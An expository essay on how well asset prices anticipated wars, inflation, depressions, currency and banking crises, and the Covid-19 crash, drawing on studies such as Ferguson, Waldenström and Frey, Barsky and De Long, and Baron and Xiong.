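European investors in the 1930s had seen what happened to bonds and currencies after 1914, and they sold much earlier before the Second World War. In London, German government bonds began to fall almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds began to slide in 1935. The pound weakened against the dollar from February 1938, nineteen months before Britain declared war. Ferguson concludes that investors priced in the war at least one year before it began, and perhaps as many as three.

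The longer estimate is less certain. Many governments were defaulting or blocking payments abroad after the Depression, so German bonds could have fallen without any fear of war. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936, but its profits would have grown with rearmament even without a war. The evidence from 1938 is better because several markets moved together. The pound slipped, gold rose by 8 percent in London between February and December, and the Bank of England lost reserves. The Munich agreement of September 30, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in return for peace, interrupted these trends only briefly.

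Informed people disagreed at the time, which makes the prices more valuable as evidence. The *Financial Times* supported appeasing Hitler, and in January 1939 the governor of the Bank of England, Montagu Norman, did not think war was likely that year. Prices were more consistent with the view of *The Economist*, which had written after Munich that few people in London's financial district could have ignored the strong possibility of war.

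Investors who foresaw the Second World War could not tell from that alone what to buy. The experience of 1914 suggested that American shares and gold would do better than British shares. But between September 1939 and May 1945, British shares rose by 63 percent, while American shares rose by 6 percent in pounds.

Waldenström and Frey looked for similar foresight in Denmark, Norway, Finland and Sweden, using government bond yields from 1938 to 1940. Their method divides each series into segments with different average yields:

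yield on date t = average yield in segment j + random error

Waldenström and Frey used a statistical procedure to find the dates that best separate the segments, without any historical information. They compared those dates with political events only afterwards. The gap between the averages of two neighboring segments measures how far yields shifted.

In neutral Stockholm, Danish yields rose in late March 1939, after Germany seized the rest of Czechoslovakia. They rose by another 136 basis points in late August, around the time of the German-Soviet pact, and by 215 in early December, after the Soviet Union attacked Finland. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on April 9, 1940, just over a year after the first of these rises and seven months after the second. Norwegian yields in Stockholm had risen by 201 basis points in early September 1939 and by 176 in late December. Finnish yields there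 rose by 862 basis points in early September, about twelve weeks before the Soviet attack.

Most of the historians Waldenström and Frey consulted say that Danes and Norwegians felt safe until the invasion. The Finnish government was sending troops home in the second half of November 1939. Bond prices therefore add to the written record, although banks, insurers and brokers probably did most of the trading and may have been more worried than the public. These traders also made mistakes. Norwegian yields in Oslo fell by 55 basis points in mid-March 1940, after Finland and the Soviet Union made peace, less than a month before the Germans landed.

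Swedish bond yields also rose, by 66 basis points when war broke out in Europe, 44 after the attack on Finland and 15 after the invasions of Denmark and Norway. Sweden stayed at peace, so its bondholders were compensated for a risk that never materialized, which is another example of the peso problem. A study of only invaded countries would leave Sweden out.

Waldenström and Frey also estimated the probability of war by dividing the yield just before an invasion by its peak just after. For Norwegian bonds in Stockholm this is 7 percent divided by 13 percent, or 54 percent. The calculation overstates the odds, because a bond yields something even when war is impossible. Taking away the two earlier shifts leaves a peacetime yield of about 3.2 percent, and dividing that by 13 percent would give a 25 percent chance of war in a period of complete calm. A better estimate compares the rise that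 had already happened with the full rise from peace to war:

(7.0 − 3.2) / (13.0 − 3.2) = 39 percent

The same correction lowers their figure for Finland from about 35 percent to 29 percent. Even the corrected figures are only rough market-implied probabilities. Foreign creditors also feared worse treatment than domestic ones, which helps explain why Danish yields rose by only 51 basis points in Copenhagen in late August. But the figures indicate that traders took the danger seriously and still thought peace more likely than not.

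*World War II as reflected on capital markets* (Frey and Kucher 2000) searched for breaks in monthly government bond prices on the Swiss market from 1929 to 1949, comparing averages between 48-month windows. Monthly data often can't show whether a fall came just before or just after an event, so this evidence is better for identifying what mattered to investors than for measuring lead times. A companion paper, *Wars and Markets* (Frey and Kucher 1999), found that German and Austrian bond prices responded to the outbreak of war and to the loss and recovery of national sovereignty, but not to Germany's surrender in 1945. Waldenström and Frey report that the Swiss prices did respond to the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. The most likely reason they did not respond to the surrender is that investors had long expected it.

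### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw them. Historians generally consider those days the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war, but Ferguson found that prices of shares, currencies and commodities hardly moved. Investors had reacted more strongly to the invasion of South Korea in June 1950, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell from 224 to 214, about 4.5 percent, and commodity prices rose sharply.

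Markets reacted more strongly in 1950 than in 1962, although the war feared in 1950 would have been less destructive. The Soviet Union then had at most five usable atomic bombs, and a world war might still have resembled the Second World War, with shortages, inflation and rearmament. In 1962 Kennedy spoke of a war that would kill 200 million people.

Investors didn't know that American bombers had gone to the highest alert short of war on October 25, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. Official controls also limited movements in gold and currencies, the usual refuges. But anyone who read a newspaper knew about hydrogen bombs, so Ferguson prefers another explanation that *The Economist* gave at the time, which is that the consequences of nuclear war were beyond business calculation and most investors sensibly did nothing.

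As with human extinction, share prices are little guide to the odds of a total war that would make money useless, because an investor who sells has only a few days to spend the cash. If a limited war would cut share prices by 30 percent, a 1 percent fall implies that its chance is about 3 percent among the outcomes in which money still matters. The same fall is consistent with a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of total war. The calm of October 1962 is therefore some evidence that investors thought a limited war unlikely, but it shows almost nothing about how likely they thought a nuclear war was. Neither war happened, so investors did not fail to foresee one.

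### Ukraine in 2022

For weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the American and British governments warned publicly that it might. Margalef (2024), in *Disaster Risk through Investors' Eyes*, estimated how seriously bond investors took the danger. He calculated what the bonds of about 50 countries would cost if investors considered only current growth and inflation, and compared this with actual prices. He then used a statistical model to remove from the difference any patterns common to all countries or to bonds of a given maturity, and attributed what remained for each country and date to the risk of disaster. To convert the remainder for Ukraine into a probability of war, he assumed that an interstate war leads to default half the time and that creditors then lose 56 percent.

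The estimated probability of war was low two months before the invasion and rose a little in the last six weeks. It stayed fairly low even after Russian troops began exercises in Belarus on February 10 and Russia recognized two breakaway regions on February 21, then jumped once the invasion began. The timing of the jump is much more reliable than the estimated level before it, which depends on the assumed losses. If investors expected a smaller war in the east that would cost creditors half as much, the same bond prices would imply roughly twice the probability. The model also fits loosely, since its theoretical prices have a coefficient of 0.1 in explaining actual prices, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

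Margalef argues that markets would not have reacted strongly if investors had anticipated the war accurately. That would be true only if investors had been nearly certain of war, since prices also jump after an event that investors had correctly considered unlikely. Governments with access to secret intelligence had announced what they expected, and traders gave those announcements little weight, which is better evidence that investors misjudged the risk.

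The broadest study of the question, Chadefaux's *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), has the same problem. It used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought each interstate and civil war between 1816 and 2007. It found that investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and react with surprise afterwards, and that their record had not improved in two centuries. But it included only wars that happened, not crises that ended without war, so it would have found some surprise even if investors had judged the odds correctly.

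Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023) make a similar objection in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, arguing that prices can rationally fall after fighting starts. They compared bond prices after 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020 with bond prices in countries that had no conflict. When a government was one of the combatants, its bonds had fallen by 1.2 cents on the dollar after fifteen days. Their model of how much prices should have fallen implies that investors priced in only 14 percent of the shock at first and about 75 percent by day fifteen. Prices reacted less when the news media had covered a conflict heavily in the preceding weeks, so investors partly anticipated some outbreaks. They also report that Ukraine's bonds fell to 22 cents on the dollar within a month of the invasion.

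### Foresight and quick reaction

| Event | Lead time | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First World War | Days in most markets, two to three weeks for Austrian bonds | Quick reaction, after investors gave war too low a probability |
| Russian default, 1918 | Unclear, but a large fall came before the default | Mostly reaction to the revolution, then too much hope of rescue |
| End of slavery | Up to five years | Possible foresight, but the cause of the fall is in dispute |
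| Second World War, London | One year, perhaps three | Foresight of the war, but not of which assets would do well |
| Invasion of Denmark and Norway | Seven months or more | Foresight, at odds below even |
| Cuban missile crisis | None | No verdict, because war did not come |
| Invasion of Ukraine | At most six weeks, and slight | Quick reaction, despite public warnings |

The two clear cases of foresight both concern the Second World War, and both consisted largely of quick reactions to earlier news. Most of the large shifts in Nordic yields coincided with a pact, an annexation or an attack on another country, and bondholders anticipated that Denmark or Norway might be next. In July 1914 investors had the assassination to react to, but for almost a month most of them did not connect it with a war among the great powers.

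## Inflation, depression, currency and banking crises

Markets ought to anticipate economic upheavals better than wars, because thousands of professionals study the economic conditions that directly affect asset prices. Bond investors can ignore politics for years, but inflation changes the real value of every payment they receive from an ordinary bond. Interest rates also depend directly on whether a currency will keep its value, and bank shares depend on whether borrowers will repay.

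### Gold and the rising prices after 1896

The Yale economist Irving Fisher gave the link between interest rates and inflation its standard form:

interest rate = required real return + expected inflation

If investors come to expect 3 percentage points more inflation and the real return they require stays the same, interest rates should rise by 3 points. Economists call this the Fisher effect.

The gold standard offers a good test. Governments fixed the value of their currencies in gold, so a mining boom could raise the money supply without any change of policy. American and British prices tended to fall until 1896 and then rose until the First World War. Barsky and De Long (1991), in *Forecasting Pre-World War I Inflation*, found that US inflation was 3.1 points higher after 1896 than before, while interest rates were no higher. An earlier version, Barsky and De Long (1988), covers a slightly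 longer period and gives these averages, in percent a year:

| | 1870–1896 | 1897–1913 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US inflation | −1.8 | 2.0 | +3.8 |
| US three-month interest rate | 5.7 | 4.6 | −1.1 |
| US railroad bond yield | 4.7 | 3.6 | −1.1 |
| British inflation | −0.6 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| British three-month interest rate | 2.8 | 3.1 | +0.3 |
| British consol yield | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

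Railroad bonds therefore yielded about 6.5 percent a year after inflation until 1896, and only 1.6 percent afterwards.

Whether this was a failure of foresight depends on whether investors could have predicted the inflation. Past inflation was almost useless as a guide, since the correlation between one quarter's US inflation and the next was 0.02. Gold output was more informative. Prospectors discovered the main gold reef of the Rand, around what is now Johannesburg, in 1886. Its ore was poor, but a new cyanide process made it profitable, and world gold production doubled in the 1890s and again by 1910. Barsky and De Long estimated that one extra percentage point of growth in the world's gold stock preceded about 2.1 points of extra US inflation. Gold explained only 16 percent of the variation in yearly inflation, but a similar relationship held for British wholesale prices as far back as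 1848, so investors in the 1890s could have learned it from the Californian and Australian gold rushes.

Barsky and De Long then isolated the part of inflation that gold output predicted and measured how closely interest rates followed it. Full adjustment would produce a coefficient of 1, but their five estimates, for short and long rates in both countries, ranged from −0.27 to 0.09. They calculated that Americans' expected inflation should have risen by at least 3 percentage points between 1890 and 1910. Fisher concluded at the time that the gold had "caught merchants napping."

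Barsky and De Long are more forgiving, because they also read what *The Economist* wrote about gold. Its editors followed the mines closely and believed that more money meant higher prices. Yet in 1895 they doubted that South Africa's Rand goldfield would ever match those of California and Australia, in 1897 they thought many of its mines barely profitable, and in 1904 their South African correspondent expected output to peak within a few years. The first inflation forecast Barsky and De Long found in the magazine was in a reader's letter of 1908, twelve years after prices had started to rise. American economists disagreed about whether gold affected prices at all.

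A small model shows how much such doubts should have mattered:

expected inflation = g × ρ(1 − θ) / (1 + λ(1 − ρ))

Here g is the growth rate of the gold stock, ρ is the chance that the mining boom lasts another year, and θ is the share of the new gold's effect that banks and governments offset by holding larger reserves. λ measures how much people reduce their money holdings when they expect inflation. If g is 3 percent, expected inflation is also 3 percent when the boom is certain to last and there is no offset. With a 90 percent chance of another year, a 30 percent offset and a λ of 3, it is only about 1.5 percent. Reasonable doubts could therefore justify interest rates adjusting by half as much, but they can't easily justify no adjustment at all.

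American rates before 1897 may also have included compensation for the risk of a devaluation that never happened. The populist movement wanted the government to coin silver freely, which could have cut the dollar's value by up to 25 percent. After the movement's defeat in 1896, the gap between American and British short-term rates shrank from 2.6 to 1.6 points. If that whole point had been compensation for the risk, investors put the chance of devaluation at 4 percent a year, or about even over seventeen years. Historians generally think the populists' chances were much lower. Subtracting the full point from the earlier three-month rate still leaves it at 4.7 percent, about the same as the later rate, when it should have been several points lower.

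Later research qualifies this finding but does not overturn it. Gerlach and Stuart, in *Have we under-estimated inflation persistence before WW1?*, argue that errors in old price data hide much of the persistence of inflation, and that correcting for them roughly doubles the estimate. Investors in the 1890s could not make that correction, so it is hard to fault them for missing this persistence. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2013), in *Searching for Irving Fisher*, compared Austrian perpetual bonds that paid in silver with others that paid in gold. The gap between their yields measures how much investors expected silver to lose value against gold, and these expectations were persistent. Investors evidently priced some monetary risks, but comparing the two metals cannot show whether anyone expected gold itself to lose value.

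### The inflation of the 1970s and its end

Short-term interest rates followed inflation much more closely after the Second World War. Barsky, in *The Fisher Hypothesis and the Forecastability and Persistence of Inflation*, reports that the US correlation between the two was −0.17 from 1860 to 1939 and 0.71 from 1950 to 1979. He attributes the change to the fact that inflation had become persistent, so this year's inflation was a good forecast of next year's. Someone lending for three months could therefore do well by assuming that inflation would stay where it was, but someone lending for ten years needed to know when it would change.

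The table below compares the average yield on ten-year US Treasury notes with consumer price inflation over the ten years before and after. If investors required a real return of about 3%, the inflation they expected was roughly the yield minus 3 points. All figures are percentages per year.

| Year | Ten-year yield | Yield minus 3 | Inflation, previous ten years | Inflation, next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
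| 1965 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| 1975 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1980 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 1985 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 1990 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

In all six years, the estimate of expected inflation is within 1.6 percentage points of inflation over the previous decade but more than 2 points away from inflation over the next. It is too low in 1965, 1970 and 1975, and too high in 1980, 1985 and 1990. People who bought in 1965 and held for ten years lost more than 1 percent a year after inflation, while those who bought in 1985 gained about 7 percent a year.

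Yields did not rise promptly even after conspicuous changes of policy. On August 15, 1971, President Nixon ended the right of foreign governments to exchange dollars for gold, the dollar's last formal link to the metal. The ten-year yield fell from about 6.7 percent in July to 5.9 percent in October. Nixon had announced a freeze on wages and prices in the same speech, and investors may have expected it to hold down inflation, but inflation averaged 8.4 percent over the following decade.

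The opposite happened after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve began tightening policy to reduce inflation. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from an average of 9.3 percent in September 1979 to 15.3 percent in September 1981, although inflation over the next ten years averaged only about 4 percent.

The yields of the 1980s are harder to interpret than those of the 1960s, because the required real return was probably unusually high. Tight monetary policy and large government deficits both tend to raise it, and investors may have wanted extra compensation after losing so much to inflation. If they required 5 percent in 1985 instead of 3, they expected inflation of 5.6 percent, which was still 2 points too high. They may also have been pricing in a real risk that the Fed would stop fighting inflation, as the traders in Lewis's study of short-term rates did. Neither explanation works for 1965,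 when investors accepted a yield of 4.3 percent, because anyone who expected 5.5 percent inflation and wanted a positive real return would have required more than 5.5 percent.

### The Great Depression

American consumer prices fell by almost a third after 1929, and output fell by about as much. Shares crashed that October, but most of the loss came later. The Dow Jones index fell from a peak of 381 in September 1929 to 199 in November. By April 1930, six months after the crash, it was back at 294, a level that reflected a serious recession at worst. It then fell 86 percent, to 41 in July 1932.

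Professional forecasters did no better. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988) asked how long forecasters should have needed to realize how severe the slump would be. They studied the predictions of the Harvard Economic Service and of Fisher, which were systematically too optimistic in 1929 and the early 1930s. Applying modern statistical methods to the data the forecasters had collected, they found nothing to suggest that the optimism was unwarranted. The forecasters therefore did not misread their own data, but different data, or a better theory of what bank failures do to an economy, might have warned them.

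Explanations of the Depression depend partly on whether investors expected prices to fall. A one-year loan at 4 percent has an expected real interest rate of 4 percent if the borrower expects stable prices, but almost 16 percent if the borrower expects prices to fall by 10 percent, because next year's dollars will be worth more. Fisher's debt-deflation theory attributes the depth of the slump to borrowers who had not expected deflation and whose debts grew in real terms. If they had expected it, very high real interest rates would have discouraged borrowing from the start, which would support explanations based on monetary contraction.

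Hamilton (1992), in *Was the Deflation during the Great Depression Anticipated?*, inferred traders' expectations from the prices of commodity futures, which are contracts to buy goods such as wheat or cotton at a fixed price on a later date. If cotton costs 10 cents a pound today and 10.5 cents for delivery in six months, traders appear to expect a rise of about 5 percent. Hamilton converted these expectations into inflation forecasts using the historical correlation between commodity and consumer prices.

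Futures prices were well above current prices for most commodities during most of the Depression, so the collapse of farm prices evidently surprised many traders. According to Hamilton, traders expected stable consumer prices in the first year and some deflation later, though less than occurred. *Was the deflation of the Depression anticipated?*, which presents the same futures evidence, estimates that traders expected about half the actual price declines in the second and third years.

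In the same year, Cecchetti (1992), in *Prices during the Great Depression*, used the behavior of the price level and interest rates to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Price changes were strongly correlated from one period to the next, so a month of falling prices made another more likely. Anyone who understood this would have expected deflation to continue once it had begun. Cecchetti concluded that people anticipated the deflation three to six months ahead, and that real interest rates were therefore very high early in the Depression.

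Both methods have a weakness: Cecchetti's relies partly on people having recognized a statistical pattern that economists measured much later, and Hamilton's relies on an old relationship between farm prices and other prices holding in an extraordinary slump. *Can inflation expectations be measured using commodity futures prices?* (Saleuddin and Coffman, 2018) objects that the studies using futures ignored how those markets worked. Storage costs are one reason for caution. When unsold wheat piles up, the futures price has to exceed the current price by enough to pay for warehouses and interest, or nobody would hold the stock. That gap is weak evidence of expected changes in other prices, such as those of shoes or rent.

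Cecchetti and Hamilton disagree less than they seem to. Cecchetti argues that people expected deflation to continue after it had started, and Hamilton also finds that they expected some of the deflation after the first year. Neither found that markets expected the collapse before it began.

Expectations could still change quickly when governments made a clear break with the past. In *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2023) estimated inflation expectations in 27 countries from more than 1,500 economic series. Where a country left the gold standard on a well-defined date, expected inflation clearly rose afterwards, and several statistical methods indicate that leaving caused the rise. In the 1970s, by contrast, bond investors took years to adjust to a dollar without gold.

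### The European currency crisis of 1992

Members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism promised to keep their currencies within narrow bands around agreed rates. In mid-September 1992, heavy selling forced Britain and Italy out. Because the bands had kept exchange rates from moving much before then, economists look for signs in interest rates that investors expected a devaluation. As with the Mexican peso, investors who feared one would have demanded more interest on pounds than on German marks.

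The gap in interest rates needs one correction before it measures that fear. A currency near the bottom of its band can be expected to recover a little if the band holds, and this hope lowers the interest investors require. Removing it gives

expected loss from devaluation = interest gap − expected loss within the band

A small interest gap can exist even when investors see a substantial chance of devaluation. Suppose three-month interest rates are 10 percent a year in London and 9.7 percent in Frankfurt, a gap worth 0.075 percent over three months. If a devaluation would cost investors 10 percent and they expect no movement within the band, the implied chance of devaluation is less than 1 percent. But if they expect the pound to recover by 1 percent within the band, the expected loss from devaluation is 1.075 percent, and the implied chance is about 11 percent.

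Rose and Svensson (1994), in *European Exchange Rate Credibility Before the Fall*, estimated devaluation expectations from daily data since the start of the European Monetary System. They found few signs of trouble before late August 1992, about three weeks before the crisis. They conclude that the size of the crisis surprised both policymakers and private investors. Investors had come to trust the agreed exchange rates more over the preceding five years, when there was no general realignment, much as bond buyers in 1965 expected low inflation to continue after a decade of it.

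Other evidence of strain comes from *Imported or Home Grown?*, in which Eichengreen and Naef built a daily index of pressure on each currency using new data on central bank intervention. The index is designed to capture pressure that the exchange rate can hide, since a central bank can hold the rate steady by spending reserves on its own currency even as selling increases. They found that the dollar's fall against the mark added to the pressure on the other European currencies. Traders could see the dollar falling, but the full record of intervention was not public, so the index measures the strain better than they could at the time.

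### Bank shares after credit booms

The best evidence on banking crises starts from booms, including those that ended quietly, and so avoids the bias of studying only disasters. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, collected data on 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured each country's credit expansion as

(bank credit / GDP now − bank credit / GDP three years ago) / 3

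and then followed the shares of its banks for up to three years. Shareholders usually lose heavily in a banking crisis and lack the protection that governments give depositors, so they have good reason to watch for one.

Rapid credit growth made a crash in bank shares more likely. If shareholders had recognized the danger, they would have paid less for the shares during the boom, and those who bought at the lower prices would have earned a normal or higher return on average. For example, if the chance of a crash that halves a share's value rises by 20 percentage points, the price should fall by about 10 percent at once. If it doesn't, buyers' expected return will be about 10 percentage points lower than usual.

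Baron and Xiong found that when credit expansion was one standard deviation higher, bank shares returned 11.4 percentage points less over the next three years. After the largest expansions, above the 95th percentile, bank shares returned 17.9 percent less than safe assets over two years and 37.3 percent less over three.

The negative sign matters because it avoids much of the joint hypothesis problem. Investors with a large appetite for risk might accept a tiny premium for holding bank shares, but they would not knowingly accept an average loss relative to a safe asset. Baron and Xiong infer that shareholders were too optimistic or neglected the risk of a crash. They identified booms using only information available at each date, and the pattern also appears in data from 1950 to 2003, which exclude both the Depression and 2008. But the largest booms comprise only 19 separate episodes, so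 the size of the average loss is uncertain.

Baron and Xiong conclude that market prices are poor predictors of financial distress and that credit growth may be a better one. Their conclusion applies to the years before bank shares start to fall. In *Banking Crises Without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong studied 46 countries from 1870 to 2016 and found that large falls in bank shares tend to come before panics, in which depositors and other creditors rush to withdraw their money. Shareholders thus often miss the danger while it builds up but still react before depositors do.

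### What analysts knew before 2008

The American mortgage crisis shows more precisely where such a failure can lie, because the analysts who advised investors wrote down their forecasts. Lenders had made large numbers of subprime mortgages, mostly to people with past credit problems, and banks had combined them into securities that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

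change in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

An analyst could get either part wrong. To find out whether an analyst in 2005 could have known the sensitivity, Gerardi and colleagues estimated standard default models on data that ended in 2004, then supplied the house prices that actually followed. The better of the two models, based on Massachusetts property records, predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures that had occurred by the end of 2007 among people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who bought in 2005. The models did this even though house prices had hardly fallen in the years when lenders made most subprime loans.

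Bank analysts made similar forecasts at the time. In April 2006 one bank pointed out that house prices in Greeley, Colorado, had risen by only 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans, and that 20 percent of those borrowers were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen by 88 percent and only 2 percent of borrowers were behind. Extending that bank's estimates to a 20 percent fall in house prices would have given a delinquency rate of 35 percent, compared with an actual rate of 39 percent for a comparable group of loans.

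Another bank's report, from August 2005, even put probabilities on the future of house prices:

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

The analysts calculated that a meltdown would cost investors 17.1 percent of the money originally lent. House prices over the next three years were slightly worse than in that scenario, and by 2008 the market price of similar securities implied losses of 17 to 22 percent. The forecast of losses if house prices fell was therefore nearly right. But the analysts gave a meltdown only a 5 percent probability, so it added less than 1 percentage point to the expected loss. At 40 percent it would have added almost 7 points, and the securities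 would have looked much worse to a buyer.

Some forecasters were wrong even about how large losses would be if house prices fell. The rating agency Standard & Poor's predicted losses of only 5.8 percent in a scenario where house prices fell 30 percent for half the loans and 10 percent for the rest. Analysts at one bank replied that their own figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high, but they were still optimistic because they thought a national fall in house prices was a remote possibility. They noted that prices had not fallen nationally in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at a rival bank pointed out that this was true only before adjusting for inflation.

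Market prices also moved late. The cost of insuring the riskier subprime securities against default did not change in 2006, although house prices stopped rising that summer and published figures showed a fall by the end of the year. It began to climb in early 2007, about half a year before the wider financial crisis started in August and well over a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The rise was a useful early warning of the financial crisis, but it came too late to forecast the fall in house prices.

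A few investors bought this insurance while it was cheap. One was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages. His team calculated that house prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and by more than 7 percent a year since then. To return to trend, they would have to fall by almost 40 percent. His funds made about $15 billion in 2007. The calculation used only public data, but other sensible people looked at similar data and did not expect a crash.

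### Was 5 percent a reasonable estimate?

*Reasonable People Did Disagree* (Gerardi, Foote and Willen, Boston Fed, 2010) defends the optimists about house prices on the grounds that economists gave them little reason to think otherwise. It describes those who warned of a bubble as a minority and most research as agnostic. House prices were high by some past standards, but there were well-reasoned arguments that they were justified, and economic theory offers little guidance on the right level. On this view, a forecast can be wrong and still have been reasonable when analysts made it.

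The crash is a single event, so it is only weak evidence against the 5 percent probability. In her comment on the study by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas writes that the crisis does not by itself show what probability analysts should have assigned.

Lucas nonetheless thinks there were other signs of danger. House prices had risen at an unprecedented rate, so an unprecedented fall was conceivable. By 2004 the extra yield on risky corporate debt was less than half its historical average, even though companies were issuing much more of it. She also distrusts the analysts' reports, because banks used them to sell securities and a high probability of a crash would have discouraged buyers. She thinks many investors recognized the risk and took it deliberately. If so, yields were low in those years more because investors tolerated risk than because they were unaware of it.

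The reports can't settle this because nobody knows how much investors believed them. The longer record of bank shares counts against Lucas's explanation, at least for shareholders, because a taste for risk does not explain buying shares that on average returned less than safe assets over three years. The record also suggests that 5 percent was too low. Losses after major credit booms recurred across countries and decades, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single crash, and lending to American home buyers was growing very fast in 2005. Analysts who used only American house prices since 1972 had no such crash in their data, but a longer history covering more countries would have included several.

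## Pandemics and secrets: when few people held the decisive information

The mortgage analysts of 2005 worked from house prices and loan records that any large investor could obtain. In other cases only a small group can judge what is coming, because the evidence is technical or a government keeps it secret. Prices then depend on whether members of that group trade or convince people who do. Investors reacted late to Covid-19, although much of the evidence was public. In the 1950s and early 1960s, however, the shares of several companies rose within days of secret decisions to overthrow foreign governments.

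### Covid-19 from December 2019 to March 2020

Scientists had expected an outbreak of this kind. In a March 2019 paper, researchers in Wuhan concluded that future coronavirus outbreaks like SARS would originate from bats, with an increased probability of starting in China (cited in Ramelli and Wagner, *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, 2020). Few business leaders were thinking about it. The World Economic Forum's risk report of January 15, 2020, ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and rated them quite unlikely.

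The table compares the news with closing values of the S&P 500 and the VIX. The VIX uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days, expressed as an annualized percentage. Its historical average is about 20.

| Date | News | S&P 500 | VIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec. 31 | World Health Organization (WHO) learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 3,231 | 14 |
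| Jan. 21 | First confirmed US case, a day after China confirms human-to-human transmission | 3,321 | 13 |
| Jan. 31 | Day after the WHO declares an international emergency | 3,226 | 19 |
| Feb. 19 | Record high for US shares | 3,386 | 14 |
| Feb. 24 | First trading day after Italy locks down towns near Milan | 3,226 | 25 |
| Feb. 25 | US health official warns that the virus will spread in American communities | 3,128 | 28 |
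| March 11 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 2,741 | 54 |
| March 16 | Record high for the VIX | 2,386 | 83 |
| March 23 | Federal Reserve announces support for corporate credit; low point for shares | 2,237 | 62 |

The index lost 34 percent from its high to its low. The lead time depends on which event investors were supposed to foresee. When the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, shares had been falling for three weeks and had lost 19 percent. But there was no lead time before the virus's spread to Europe, which became obvious over the weekend of February 22, only three days after the index set its record.

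To find out what worried investors, Ramelli and Wagner compared US firms within the same industry. They used 2019 data to estimate how each share normally behaved, and subtracted that from its return in 2020:

abnormal return = return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Both returns are measured above the safe interest rate. Beta is how strongly the share follows the market, and alpha is the share's usual return apart from the market's effect. From January 2 to February 21, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's exposure to China lowered its abnormal return by 2.1 percentage points. The same increase in its share of foreign revenue lowered it by another 1.6 points.

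Some of this difference had appeared by January 17, before China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people and before any US company had discussed it on a call with investors. Ramelli and Wagner think sophisticated investors may have acted on early reports from China. But the period contains only twelve trading days, and other news affected the same firms. For example, the trade agreement that the United States and China signed on January 15 should have helped exporters to China, so it may have hidden some of the damage.

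After February 24, investors turned against firms with a lot of debt or little cash, even those with hardly any foreign business. Until then they had apparently treated the virus as a problem for international trade. Now they feared that companies everywhere would lose revenue and be unable to pay their debts.

Dividend futures, which are contracts on the total dividends that an index's companies will pay in a given year, show when expectations of growth changed. Their prices depend on expected dividends and on a risk premium:

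change in futures price ≈ change in expected dividends − change in risk premium

In a panic the risk premium usually rises, so the price of dividend futures falls by more than expected dividends do, and the fall in price is a worst case for the fall in expectations. In *Coronavirus*, Gormsen and Koijen found that growth expectations began to worsen only after Italy's lockdown, and worsened further as governments restricted travel. On March 16 the worst case for GDP three years ahead was a fall of 10 percent in the United States and 12 percent in Europe. By March 18 their forecast for annual US dividend growth had dropped by 28 percent, but by July 20 the decline was only 8 percent.

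A temporary loss of dividends can't explain much of the crash. If dividends equal 2 percent of a share's price each year and fall by 28 percent for three years before recovering fully, shareholders lose only about 0.28 × 2 × 3 = 1.7 percent of the share's value. To justify a 34 percent fall, investors must have feared permanent damage or demanded a much higher return for holding shares. Ramelli and Wagner report that Gormsen and Koijen favor the second explanation, so the depth of the crash is a poor measure of how much economic damage investors expected.

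### Did investors miss a month of evidence?

Cheng (2020) argues in *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic* that investors were too slow to see the danger. Cheng notes that shares reached a record high, with the VIX well below average, four weeks after health officials confirmed the first American case.

The VIX shows roughly how small a risk investors had priced in. Its square is approximately the market-implied variance of share prices over the next 30 days. On February 19 the VIX was 14, and the actual volatility of the S&P 500 over the following month was slightly above 80. Even if shares would otherwise not have moved at all, a VIX of 14 implies at most a 14²/80² = 3 percent chance of a month that volatile. If volatility would otherwise have been 10, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent. Investors' own estimate was probably lower, since market-implied probabilities overstate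 the odds of bad times.

This calculation covers only 30 days, so it doesn't rule out that investors expected a crash in May. Share prices also reflect losses expected later, so a 10 percent chance of a 34 percent loss should have lowered the index by 3.4 percent. The index fell by about 3 percent in the second half of January, but it had more than recovered by February 19. Good news about something else could have offset the effect of continuing fear of the virus, though the low VIX makes this less likely.

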